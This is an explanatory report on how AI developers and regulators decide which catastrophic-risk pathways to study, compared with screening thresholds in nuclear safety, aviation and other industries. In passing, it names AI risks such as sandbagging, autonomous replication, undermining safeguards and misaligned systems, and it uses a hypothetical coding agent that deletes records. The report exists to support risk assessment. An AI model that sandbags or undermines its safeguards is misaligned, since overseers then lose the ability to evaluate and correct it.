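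During 2026 it became much harder to claim that the most capable models were unable to do a task. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, then examined Anthropic's wider case that the risk from Claude automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk could still be very low, but an analyst needs an adequate argument for that to justify dropping a pathway. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic was less confident about an unreleased model because the company's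 most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had capabilities at the highest level in its framework. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had slowed the release in August, when it knew only that it could not rule out this level of capability. A pathway should likewise stay on the list if the argument that the model can't carry it out fails, even if nobody has shown that the model can.

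For a small model with a narrow job, an inability claim can still be sound and easy to establish. Such claims are least useful for the newest and most capable models, where wrongly dropping a pathway could do the most harm.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to study

Both companies publish criteria for deciding which kinds of catastrophic risk deserve close attention. They apply these to broad areas, such as biological weapons, before considering individual pathways.

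OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five criteria. A risk must be:

- *plausible*, so that OpenAI can identify a causal route to severe harm;
- *measurable*, so that tests can track the capability behind it;
- *severe*, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- *net new*, in that people could not already cause the harm at that scale or cost without the latest AI;
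- *instantaneous or irremediable*, so that people feel the harm at once or cannot undo it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) notes that a capability has to meet all five criteria. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement do. OpenAI calls these three areas Tracked Categories and tests its models for them. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI stopped distinguishing between the framework's low and medium levels in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

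Requiring a risk to meet all five criteria can screen out many serious risks, even if each judgement is usually right. Suppose assessors judge each criterion correctly for a serious risk 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The risk then passes all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The nuclear list has the same weakness, because any one of its five grounds is enough to drop a hazard. Assessors using such a list should therefore require strong evidence before dropping a hazard on any one point.

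The measurability criterion is the least suitable for screening. A risk that is hard to measure may still be large, and the difficulty is a reason to study it more closely. OpenAI partly compensates by placing risks that could be severe but don't yet meet the criteria in a second group, the Research Categories. AiNews lists these as long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI continues to study them, but they don't have the High and Critical levels that trigger safeguards.

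The last criterion resembles the nuclear rule about slow hazards, except that it doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching for the harm or has time to respond. Gradual harms can therefore go unassessed. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk and said it would address them through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Monitoring is a reasonable response to slow harm if it works, but a company that no longer tests for the capability before release will learn about a problem later.

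OpenAI's practice now goes beyond the 2025 text. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach. By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review each time a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to release. Each review considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This improves on a filter based only on capability, because the same model is more dangerous when it has a login to live servers.

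Anthropic also concentrates on a few risks, because it thinks this will produce better safeguards than spreading its effort thinly. Its February 2026 report gives four criteria for choosing them:

- The potential damage is both large and likely.
- AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies and background conditions.
- The scenario survives a comparison with history, so attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past get a lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that.
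- Some further factors favour early work, such as a lack of warning signs.

The last of these reverses the second nuclear criterion by moving threats that give little warning up the list. The comparison with history needs more care, because an attack may have no precedent only because it used to be too difficult. The exception for cases that AI might change is therefore essential, but it applies only if someone thinks of the case.

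Anthropic's current policy names four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) reports that earlier versions required safeguards at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place. Since version 3, in February 2026, crossing a threshold has mostly called for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

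Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and its riskier internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of any publicly deployed model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic decides what "significantly" means. A series of small improvements should not escape analysis for long, however, because Anthropic compares each new model with the last ones it analysed, and the next regular report is due within six months anyway.

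A change in how people use an old model might not be covered until the next report, up to six months later. Whole subjects can also fall outside the filter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the Risk Report of August 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic still left cyber risks out of its core threat models. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought Anthropic had to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does monitor cyberattacks, but not as a core threat. At OpenAI, cybersecurity is a Tracked Category and the first area in which a model reached the Critical level. The two companies have similar products but have given the same risk very different amounts of formal study, which suggests that the choice of criteria matters a great deal.

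The policy requires Anthropic to state in each Risk Report how it decided which catastrophic risks to assess. Any company could copy this requirement, which lets outsiders criticise the screening as well as the result.

### What triggers closer study under laws and government rules

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The provider must then evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

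Compute is a convenient criterion because a developer knows it early and can't easily dispute it. But it is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, and the relationship between the two changes over time. In a proposal for American legislation with the same cutoff, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the cutoff. Training compute also doesn't reflect the tools, permissions and number of users that the model has after training.

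Providers of models above the line can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code has the most explicit procedure for identifying risks among these rules. Providers list possible systemic risks, examine their nature and sources, and decide which ones apply. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each identified risk then gets a full analysis, including an estimate of its likelihood and severity. A provider that follows the code must therefore assess cyberattacks and manipulation even if its own policy gives them a lower priority. The code doesn't require a study of a pathway that could ruin one company, such as the loss of its customer records, because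 that is not a systemic risk.

The code has lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Providers normally need independent outside evaluators, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says they can claim an exemption for such a model. They may also be exempt from publishing summaries of their safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers show similarity by comparing the models' benchmark scores and characteristics such as architecture. This is mostly practical when both models come from the same provider, since outsiders rarely have the information.

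This makes sense for a minor update. The reference model must have been shown to comply with the code, so a provider cannot pass the exemption along a chain of models that each differ slightly from the last. The weak point is the reliance on benchmarks, which cannot distinguish between two models that both score near the maximum. Anthropic's experience in August 2026 shows that a developer's own tests can stop registering progress. A provider should use the lighter route only if its benchmarks would have revealed a difference between the models.

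California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to explain how they assess *catastrophic risk*, which it defines first by the size of the harm. A single incident must cause 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert help with weapons of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. These thresholds are far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a $10 billion cyberattack could be catastrophic under the law but too small for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

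Widespread smaller losses are the most likely to fall outside the law's criteria. If a faulty update made coding agents delete records worth $5 million at each of 300 companies, the damage would total $1.5 billion. This would exceed the limit only if the losses counted as one incident. Even then, an ordinary mistake might not be the kind of conduct the law lists.

The two companies handle these legal definitions separately from their own. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that sets out how its practices fit the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and covers the statutory definition in other documents. An analyst at either company must therefore apply at least two filters, and a pathway dropped under one may still need study under another.

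The Australian government's procedure for its own agencies is the closest of these rules to screening a deployment. Staff first complete a threshold assessment, in which they describe the proposed use and rate its risks. The threshold assessment ends with a signed statement on whether the use needs a full assessment. Because the decision depends on the particular use, a small model can need a full assessment if the agency intends to use it for something sensitive.

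The first rating depends on what staff know at the start, and they may want the project to go ahead. A team that didn't know its backup shared a login with the agent would honestly rate permanent data loss as unlikely. A single low rating also removes every pathway in that use from detailed study. The signature makes someone answerable for the decision and leaves a record others can check. The signed statement would be more useful if it listed the facts it relied on, such as "the agent cannot reach the backup", because staff would then know which changes should reopen the question.

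### Whether any of these rules uses a share of total risk

A search found no AI rule that keeps or drops pathways by their share of the total risk. This finding is most certain for version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, whose full text contains no such rule. The published criteria in the other company and government rules concern capability, severity, training compute, similarity to an earlier model or a general risk rating. A company could still use a share of total risk in unpublished internal procedures.

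Anthropic has done some of the work needed to screen pathways by their share of total expected harm. When it chooses which threats to study, it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage by multiplying each harm's probability by its size and adding the results. Its Risk Report of August 2026 also divides the total expected harm from misalignment into parts. One part covers eight named pathways, another covers other pathways, and a third covers deliberately engineered misalignment. Screening by share would require numbers for parts like these, but Anthropic gives its conclusions about them in words, such as "low".

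Anthropic's policy also discusses how much the company's models add to the AI industry's overall risk. Anthropic uses this comparison to help justify going ahead when the overall risk is high, which also requires approval from its board and an independent trust. The comparison therefore helps Anthropic decide whether to accept a risk and doesn't affect which pathways it studies in detail.

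## Numerical screening thresholds in nuclear safety

When nuclear analysts have no obvious reason to drop a hazard, they make a rough, deliberately high estimate of how often it would damage the reactor core, and drop it if the estimate is below a set threshold. Engineers write these thresholds as powers of ten, where 10⁻⁶ per year means one in a million per year and 10⁻⁷ means one in ten million.

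### The thresholds and what they measure

American analysts mostly follow a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish together. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes two numerical tests in the 2013 edition. Analysts may drop a hazard if either holds:

- A conservative analysis puts the hazard's contribution to core damage frequency (CDF) below 10⁻⁶ per year.
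- The *design-basis event*, meaning the flood, wind or other load that engineers designed the plant to withstand, happens less than 10⁻⁵ times a year, and the probability that core damage follows it is below 0.1.

Since 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 is 10⁻⁶, the two limits together give the same result, but the analyst needs to examine only one severity of the hazard instead of all of them.

The committee behind the standard rewrote much of it in 2022 and collected the screening criteria in Part 1. The current edition, ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), makes mostly editorial changes to the 2022 text. Both tests above predate the rewrite, so an engineer preparing a licence application should take the criteria from Part 1. The numbers still seem to be in use, since EPRI's *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, a guidance page last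 reviewed in May 2026, gives both tests with the same values, which come from a 2015 EPRI report.

Other bodies use different numbers, and the numbers don't all measure the same thing. These come from the Nuclear Energy Agency's survey:

| Where the threshold comes from | Analysts may drop a hazard below | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| US standard, 2013 edition | 10⁻⁶ per year | Core damage |
| NUREG/CR-5042, an older review of hazards at American plants | 10⁻⁷ per year | Core damage |
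| Swiss regulator | 10⁻⁹ per year | Core or fuel damage |
| Canadian standard, for existing reactors | 10⁻⁷ per year | Large release of radioactivity |
| ASAMPSA_E, a European research project | 10⁻⁷ per year, or 1% of the plant's total if that is lower | Fuel damage |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), single hazards | α% of the internal-events figure | Core or fuel damage, or large early release |
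| IAEA, correlated hazards | 10% of the internal-events figure | Large early release |

*Internal events* are failures that start inside the plant, such as pipe breaks. *Correlated hazards* tend to occur together, such as high wind and heavy rain. A *large early release* is one that reaches the public before an evacuation can take effect. The survey gives the IAEA's percentage for single hazards as the symbol α rather than a number.

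The Swiss threshold for core damage is a thousand times stricter than the American one. The Canadian figure is ten times lower than the American one but may not be stricter, because it applies to large releases, which usually require the containment building to fail as well as the core. If containment failed in one in ten core damage accidents, 10⁻⁷ large releases a year would correspond to 10⁻⁶ core damage accidents a year, which is the American threshold.

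The survey also lists design-basis frequencies, which engineers use to decide how strong to build a plant. These are easy to mistake for screening thresholds. Germany requires plants to withstand earthquakes with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year and floods with a frequency of 10⁻⁴. Russia uses 10⁻⁴ for natural hazards and 10⁻⁶ for human-caused ones. A flood too rare to be in the design basis can still be an important part of the plant's risk, because the plant wasn't designed to withstand it.

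EPRI acknowledges that thresholds for core damage may understate other harms, such as those from spent fuel. Similarly, if the company with the coding agent measured every pathway only by permanent loss of records, a pathway that leaked the records to a stranger would score zero.

### The same hazard at two plants

Suppose a chemical depot near a reactor contributes 9 × 10⁻⁷ to the yearly core damage frequency (CDF). This is just under 10⁻⁶, so analysts using the American test may drop it at any plant. Leaving it out makes little difference at a plant with a total CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵, where it accounts for 1.8% of the risk, but it accounts for 18% at a safer plant with a total of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

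Under the ASAMPSA_E rule, the limit is 10⁻⁷ or 1% of the plant's total, whichever is lower, so the 1% share sets the limit only when the total is below 10⁻⁵. For the riskier plant, 1% of the total is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the limit is 10⁻⁷. For the safer plant, 1% is 5 × 10⁻⁸, so that is the limit. The depot exceeds the limit by a factor of nine at the riskier plant and eighteen at the safer one, so both plants would have to study it further.

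Without the fixed cap of 10⁻⁷, the 1% rule would require the least study from the most dangerous plants. A plant with a total of 10⁻³ could ignore a hazard that contributed almost 10⁻⁵, which is more than the entire risk of the safer plant above.

Relative thresholds are also harder to use. An analyst can't calculate 1% of the total risk without knowing the total, which depends on hazards not yet assessed. ASAMPSA_E therefore applies its 1% only where a plant already has a probabilistic assessment. The IAEA compares hazards with the risk from internal events alone, which a plant has usually modelled by the time it screens external hazards. But the reference risk changes whenever someone updates the model, so a hazard that passed last year could fail this year even if the hazard itself is unchanged.

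The Nuclear Energy Agency also lists as a problem that two plants may screen the same hazard differently if the criterion depends on plant risk. But the depot example suggests that the different treatment is often right, because the depot matters ten times as much to an accurate picture of the safer plant's risk.

A fixed threshold for AI pathways becomes a larger share of the total risk as the company's safeguards reduce that total. If the coding agent's total risk is 0.04 losses per year, a threshold of 0.002 is 5% of it. If the company then moves its backups offline and the total falls to 0.004, the same threshold is half of the total, and most of the pathways would probably fall below it.

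### Why newer reactors need different numbers

EPRI benchmarked its values against the reactors operating in about 2015 and warns that the values may need adjusting for newer designs. It chose 10⁻⁶ because it considered a contribution that small negligible compared with a plant's total core damage frequency. That is roughly true for a plant with a total of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but not for one with a total close to 10⁻⁶.

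The AP1000, a recent design from the American manufacturer Westinghouse, shows how far the fixed number can go wrong. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV*, give the following yearly core damage frequencies for it:

- internal events: 4 × 10⁻⁷
- floods: 2 × 10⁻⁷
- fires: 7 × 10⁻⁷
- an allowance for earthquakes: 9 × 10⁻⁷

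The total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, but every item on the list is below 10⁻⁶, so an analyst who applied the American test to each one could drop them all. Nobody does this, because analysts handle earthquakes and internal fires separately, but the test could still exclude an external hazard as large as the earthquake allowance.

Older plants have also fixed many of their internal weaknesses since Ravindra and Banon's review in the 1980s, and the Nuclear Energy Agency notes that external hazards now make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

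*RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2020 guide to acceptable risk assessments, addresses designs whose internal-events core damage frequency (CDF) is below 10⁻⁶. It says that for these designs, the screening value for initiating events "may need to be adjusted" to the plant's baseline risk, meaning the plant's own estimated risk.

Fiely and colleagues at Westinghouse report a similar provision for external hazards and treat it as a requirement. They infer that the original threshold was meant to be 1% of 10⁻⁴ per year, the highest total CDF at which the NRC still accepts certain voluntary risk-based changes. For a new plant with an internal-events CDF of about 10⁻⁶, the equivalent threshold is 10⁻⁸. The short cut then applies to hazards with a frequency below 10⁻⁷ and a conditional probability below 0.1.

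They then apply the new threshold to solar flares, a hazard that can easily be dismissed for older plants. Flares can disrupt the power grid, and a moderate one might cut off a plant's outside power about 0.02 times a year. The chance of core damage after such a loss is about one in a million, so moderate flares contribute 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year to the core damage frequency. For flares larger than any on record, they count 400 years without one as half an event, which gives 0.5/400, or 0.00125 a year, and adds another 1.25 × 10⁻⁹. The total is nearly fifty times below the old threshold but about twice the new one. A better estimate would require studying the physics of the sun, because the historical record is too short.

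The paper offers three solutions. One is to set the limit at 1% of the total from all hazards, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the AP1000, instead of 1% of internal events alone, which gives only 4 × 10⁻⁹. This seems reasonable, since the purpose is to find out whether a hazard matters to the plant's overall risk. The solar flares would fall almost exactly on the higher limit.

Another proposal is to stop refining estimates for events that would destroy any plant, however well designed, because engineers can't learn anything from them about the design. The paper puts the frequency of a super-eruption at Yellowstone at 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and suggests that plants within 60 miles could screen it out because the eruption would devastate the area anyway. But that is a poor reason to leave the eruption out of a comparison between sites, because engineers could still learn from it where not to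 build.

The last proposal is to screen out events so destructive that damage to a reactor would add little to the harm. It is more convincing for a meteorite over 1.5 km across, which would endanger much of the world's population. Westinghouse would save money under all three proposals, but its staff fairly complain that a safer plant currently needs more work to screen out the same flare.

### Hazards with a cliff edge

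Some hazards do little damage up to a certain point and severe damage just beyond it. Engineers call this a *cliff-edge effect*. For example, a flood wall keeps out water that stays below its top, but a flood only ten centimetres higher than the wall may disable the pumps and the backup power at the same time.

The American short cut can screen out a hazard that is well above the threshold. Suppose floods that reach at least the design-basis height happen 8 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, and a flood of exactly that height has a 0.02 probability of causing core damage. Both figures are within the short cut's limits. But if half of these floods go over the wall and almost certainly cause core damage, the real contribution is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year, four times the threshold. The short cut is safe only if the analyst uses the average probability of core damage over all the floods counted.

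EPRI reviewed screening practice after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi. It tells analysts to lower the threshold when a hazard could suddenly become much worse near a physical or design limit (a "cliff edge"), but its guidance page doesn't give a figure. Engineers in Belgium use a specific one, which *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium* (Golovchuk and Van Opstal, 2018) attributes to EPRI's recommendations. They normally drop a hazard that happens less than 10⁻⁶ times a year, but lower the threshold to 10⁻⁷ if there is evidence of a nearby cliff edge or of a possible design weakness.

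The extra factor of ten allows for error in the estimated frequency, which is necessary for cliff-edge hazards. According to Grabaskas, Chen and Denning (2022), in *The Regulatory Treatment of Low Frequency External Events*, historical data do not cover the most extreme hazards, so frequency estimates become less certain as hazards become rarer. The probability that the plant's systems fail also approaches one, so the accident frequency almost equals the hazard frequency, which is the least certain number in the calculation. A small error in the height of the wall or the flood could change the result substantially.

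For new American reactors, engineers can avoid using these frequencies by showing with 95% confidence that the plant has at most a 5% chance of failing in an earthquake 1.67 times as strong as the one it was designed for. The original proposal was a factor of two, EPRI suggested 1.5, and the commissioners chose 1.67. Grabaskas and colleagues think the main advantage of such a test is that it uses the best-supported part of the earthquake data, but they acknowledge that extending it to other hazards needs more work. An AI developer that can't estimate how often an attack will happen could similarly test a safeguard against attacks much stronger than those it was built to stop.

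### Missing reasons and unnamed statistics

Besides the missing reasons for many thresholds, the Nuclear Energy Agency criticises the guidance because few documents specify which statistic they mean.

The values in the survey range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ per year. Part of the spread isn't a problem, because some figures are for design and others for screening. But that doesn't explain the thousandfold difference between the American and Swiss thresholds for core damage, and the agency also found no technical basis for the IAEA's 10%. An analyst who doesn't know the reason for a number can't tell whether it still applies to a new kind of plant. Fiely and colleagues had to infer the purpose of 10⁻⁶ before they could scale it.

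The agency suggests that a screening threshold could be based on the worldwide disasters that risk assessments leave out. One could argue that analysts should also leave out anything rarer than these disasters, such as events at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per year. This argument is weak because leaving out one risk doesn't make another small, and a rare accident that damages only the reactor would still harm people who would otherwise have been safe.

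The choice of statistic matters most when an estimate is very uncertain, because the mean, the median and an upper bound can then be far apart. The agency's example is a small pipe break in a pressurised water reactor, with an estimated frequency between 10⁻⁶ per year at the 5th percentile and 10⁻³ at the 95th. If the uncertainty is lognormal, a common assumption for estimates that could be wrong by large factors, the median is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The mean is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, about nine times the median, because the few very high values raise it.

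Suppose a hazard's contribution to CDF has the same spread and a median of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Its mean is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and its 95th percentile about 6 × 10⁻⁶. An analyst who compares the median with the 10⁻⁶ threshold will drop the hazard, but one who uses the mean will keep it.

The American standard specifies means. Finland's design values and Germany's earthquake design value are medians, while the German flood standard doesn't specify a statistic. One newer American licensing method uses the 95th percentile and covers accident sequences in detail down to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. Grabaskas and colleagues warn that this can bring in events with a very low median frequency merely because their frequency is uncertain.

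For screening by share, the mean is the best choice because the means of all the contributions add up to the mean of the total, which isn't generally true of medians or 95th percentiles. An AI company would need to choose which statistic to use before it estimates anything, since its figures for how often an agent misbehaves could easily be as uncertain as those for the pipe break.

The Nuclear Energy Agency also cautions against singling out external hazards as too uncertain to assess, as people often do. The range for the pipe break, an ordinary internal event, spans three orders of magnitude and may be wider than that of many external hazards.

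### How two Belgian sites went from 97 hazards to four families

Belgium's nuclear plants are at Tihange, on a river, and Doel, near the coast. Golovchuk and Van Opstal screened 73 natural and 24 human-caused hazards for both sites. They began with the plainest reasons, then calculated frequencies where they needed to, and finally looked for hazards that another entry already covered. A count of their lists shows that 48 of the 97 hazards dropped out at both sites for one of four reasons:

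| Reason | Hazards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Can't happen close enough to the site | 18 | Permafrost, sandstorms, avalanches |
| Can't start an accident | 9 | Fog, humidity, airborne swarms |
| Slow enough to deal with | 6 | Extreme air temperature, rodents |
| Too rare, or adds too little to CDF | 15 | Tornadoes, aircraft crashes, meteorites |

Other hazards were screened out at only one site. For example, storm surges can't reach Tihange, and dam failures don't threaten Doel. The remaining hazards fell into four groups: earthquakes, external flooding, loss of the main cooling water, and loss of outside power.

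The last two families contain many hazards that were first listed separately. The analysts put ten under loss of cooling water, including jellyfish, ice and ship collisions, and twelve under loss of outside power, including storms and forest fires. The plants' risk models already had a general frequency for each kind of loss, and the analysts assumed it was high enough to cover all the causes. They had too little reliable data to estimate the frequency of each cause of lost cooling water. Grouping the hazards keeps their risk in the total but no longer shows which cause matters most. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that, in recent American licence applications, inclusion in another hazard is not accepted as the only reason for dropping one.

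Even the plain reasons for dropping a hazard involved some judgment. The IAEA says volcanic ash deserves attention within 300 km of a volcano, and the West Eifel volcanoes in Germany are about 125 km from Tihange. The analysts still dropped the hazard, because most of the ash from an earlier eruption in the region had landed near the volcano and the prevailing wind doesn't blow towards the plant.

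The Belgian threshold for core damage was about 10⁻⁷ per year, ten times stricter than the American one. The analysts treated this threshold as approximate. Following the experience of an American utility, they considered each estimate's order of magnitude and how conservative it was. This makes sense because their estimates were rough. For solar storms, they assumed one severe storm every 150 years and multiplied that frequency by 0.1, a figure from engineering judgment, for the chance that such a storm would seriously affect Belgium.

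A flexible threshold can also make it easier for analysts to reach the answer they would like. For lightning, the analysts started from 66 events at American reactors and scaled the frequencies down because Belgium has far fewer strikes. The results for lightning and solar storms were near 10⁻⁷, and above it for certain reactors. The analysts found that lightning would account for about 19% of the general frequency for loss of outside power, and solar storms for about 4%, and left both in that category rather than adding them to the model separately. This made little difference because the category went on to further analysis.

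The meteorite estimate shows how much can depend on the method. Golovchuk and Van Opstal considered an object about 100 metres across, large enough to make a crater. One hits the Earth less than once in 5,200 years and damages buildings up to 24.8 km away. If the plant has a radius of 1 km, the impact has to fall within 25.8 km of its centre, in an area of about 2,090 km². The Earth's surface is 510 million km², so the frequency at the site is

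(1 / 5,200) × (2,090 / 510,000,000) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

Fiely and colleagues divided meteorites into seventeen size ranges and assumed that any impact causing winds of 100 miles per hour at the plant would damage the core. They estimated a total core damage frequency of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per year, more than seventy times the Belgian estimate. About half of it came from objects 25 to 50 metres across, which are smaller than the one in the Belgian calculation but much more common. Analysts using a threshold of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ per year can screen out meteorites under either estimate. At 10⁻⁸, the threshold for a newer reactor, they could screen them out only under the Belgian estimate.

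## Screening in aviation, chemical plants, waste disposal and dams

Reactor analysts can compare a hazard with the core damage frequency because they already have a plant model that calculates it. Engineers in other industries often have to choose what to study before they have such a number. Aircraft engineers start with how bad a failure would be. Dutch chemical safety analysts start with how much dangerous material an installation holds and how far away people are. The American rules for nuclear waste use a probability, but they also let analysts ignore anything that wouldn't change the result. Dam engineers rely on a team that knows the dam.

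### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

The designers of an airliner have to show that each catastrophic failure condition has an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. A *failure condition* is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants, such as losing all control of the rudder, together with the failures that can cause it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the number to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

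1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. The aircraft's systems caused roughly 10% of them, so all the systems of a new design together should cause no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. Analysing every hazard to check that total was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal part, which is 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

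An older European version of the guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, describes the figure of 100 as an arbitrary assumption. Unlike relative thresholds for reactors, this assumption doesn't require engineers to know the total first.

The result is less strict than it looks. The FAA accepts a calculated value up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, so a hundred conditions could add up to 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Suppose an airline type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A single condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times, which fits the FAA's definition of "extremely improbable" as something not expected in the life of the whole fleet. A hundred such conditions would cause nine accidents. In practice, most conditions must be far below the limit or there must be far fewer of them. The FAA says the numbers are not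 goals for the accident rate, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed under them and its other rules have been acceptably safe in service.

The 10⁻⁹ limit is an acceptance threshold, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites it as one. An engineer can't use it to decide which failures to analyse, because a failure has to be analysed before it can be compared with the limit.

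To copy the derivation, an AI assessor would need a stable accident rate and a rough estimate of each cause's share of it. The company with the coding agent could get these figures for lost databases, since it has a history of human engineers deleting them. Nobody has such a history for the most severe harms from AI, and Koessler and colleagues call estimates of these risks highly unreliable. The assessor would also have to choose a unit of exposure. Under a limit of 10⁻⁹ per task, an agent that performs ten million tasks a day could still cause 3.65 accidents a year.

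### How aircraft engineers decide what to analyse in depth

Aircraft engineers screen early in the design, using a *functional hazard assessment*. They take each function of the aircraft, such as braking or displaying altitude, and ask what would happen if it failed or worked incorrectly. They put each failure condition into one of five classes. This requires experience and judgment, but not failure rates.

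| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Usual depth of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | Check that the equipment can't disturb other functions |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | The same check, with a written result |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | Service record or reasoned argument; more for complex systems |
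| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | Detailed study, usually with numbers |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | Detailed study, usually with numbers |

The depth of the analysis depends most on severity, but also on complexity and similarity to older designs. For a very simple, conventional installation, engineers may be able to judge even a catastrophic condition without calculating anything. They can sometimes do the same for a complex system that closely resembles an approved one, but then they have to establish the similarity rigorously, including how the system is installed, and typically need all the design data for the older aircraft. This is much more demanding than comparing two AI models' benchmark scores, as providers may do under the EU's code of practice. The European regulator's guidance on cockpit equipment,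 in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, similarly calls for more scrutiny as equipment becomes more novel, more complex and more closely tied to other systems. A new but simple feature will therefore probably need less scrutiny than one that is both new and complex.

Judging severity is the most useful part of the aviation method for AI, because an assessor can usually do it long before anyone can estimate a frequency. But an aircraft function has a limited range of effects, whereas a general-purpose agent with wide access could do almost anything its login permits. The company should therefore classify each of its coding agent's functions separately. If it considered only the worst thing the agent could do, the rating would be "catastrophic" every time and the screening would remove nothing. Suggesting a change that an engineer must approve, for example, is a different function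 from changing live data, and the worst outcome of a suggestion may well be minor.

The engineers also have to consider functions together, because failures that are minor on their own can be hazardous in combination. For instance, a lost activity log or a delayed alert is a nuisance, but if both happen when the agent makes a wrong deletion, nobody will know what to restore.

#### Failures that probability can't excuse

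Aviation also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely the failure is. Engineers can disregard a single failure only if any knowledgeable person would conclude that it wouldn't happen, and the FAA doesn't let them use probabilities to argue this. The company's set-up would break this rule because the agent's login also reaches the backup store. The company would have to separate the logins, even though the probability of losing the backup this way is only 2%.

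The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify how often crews make errors, so where safety depends on a pilot's response, engineers instead verify that the system gives the warning, that the pilot will recognise it, and that the pilot can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time. The company can apply the same three checks to the engineer who is supposed to suspend the agent's login. If the alert goes to a channel nobody reads at night, the safeguard fails the second check and should get no credit in the screening.

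Evacuation equipment is an even closer parallel. An emergency can unfold in so many ways that the FAA considers the probabilities impossible to determine, so it exempts this equipment from the probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability tests. Many AI pathways have the same problem, and an assessor could likewise require a safeguard without first estimating how often people will need it.

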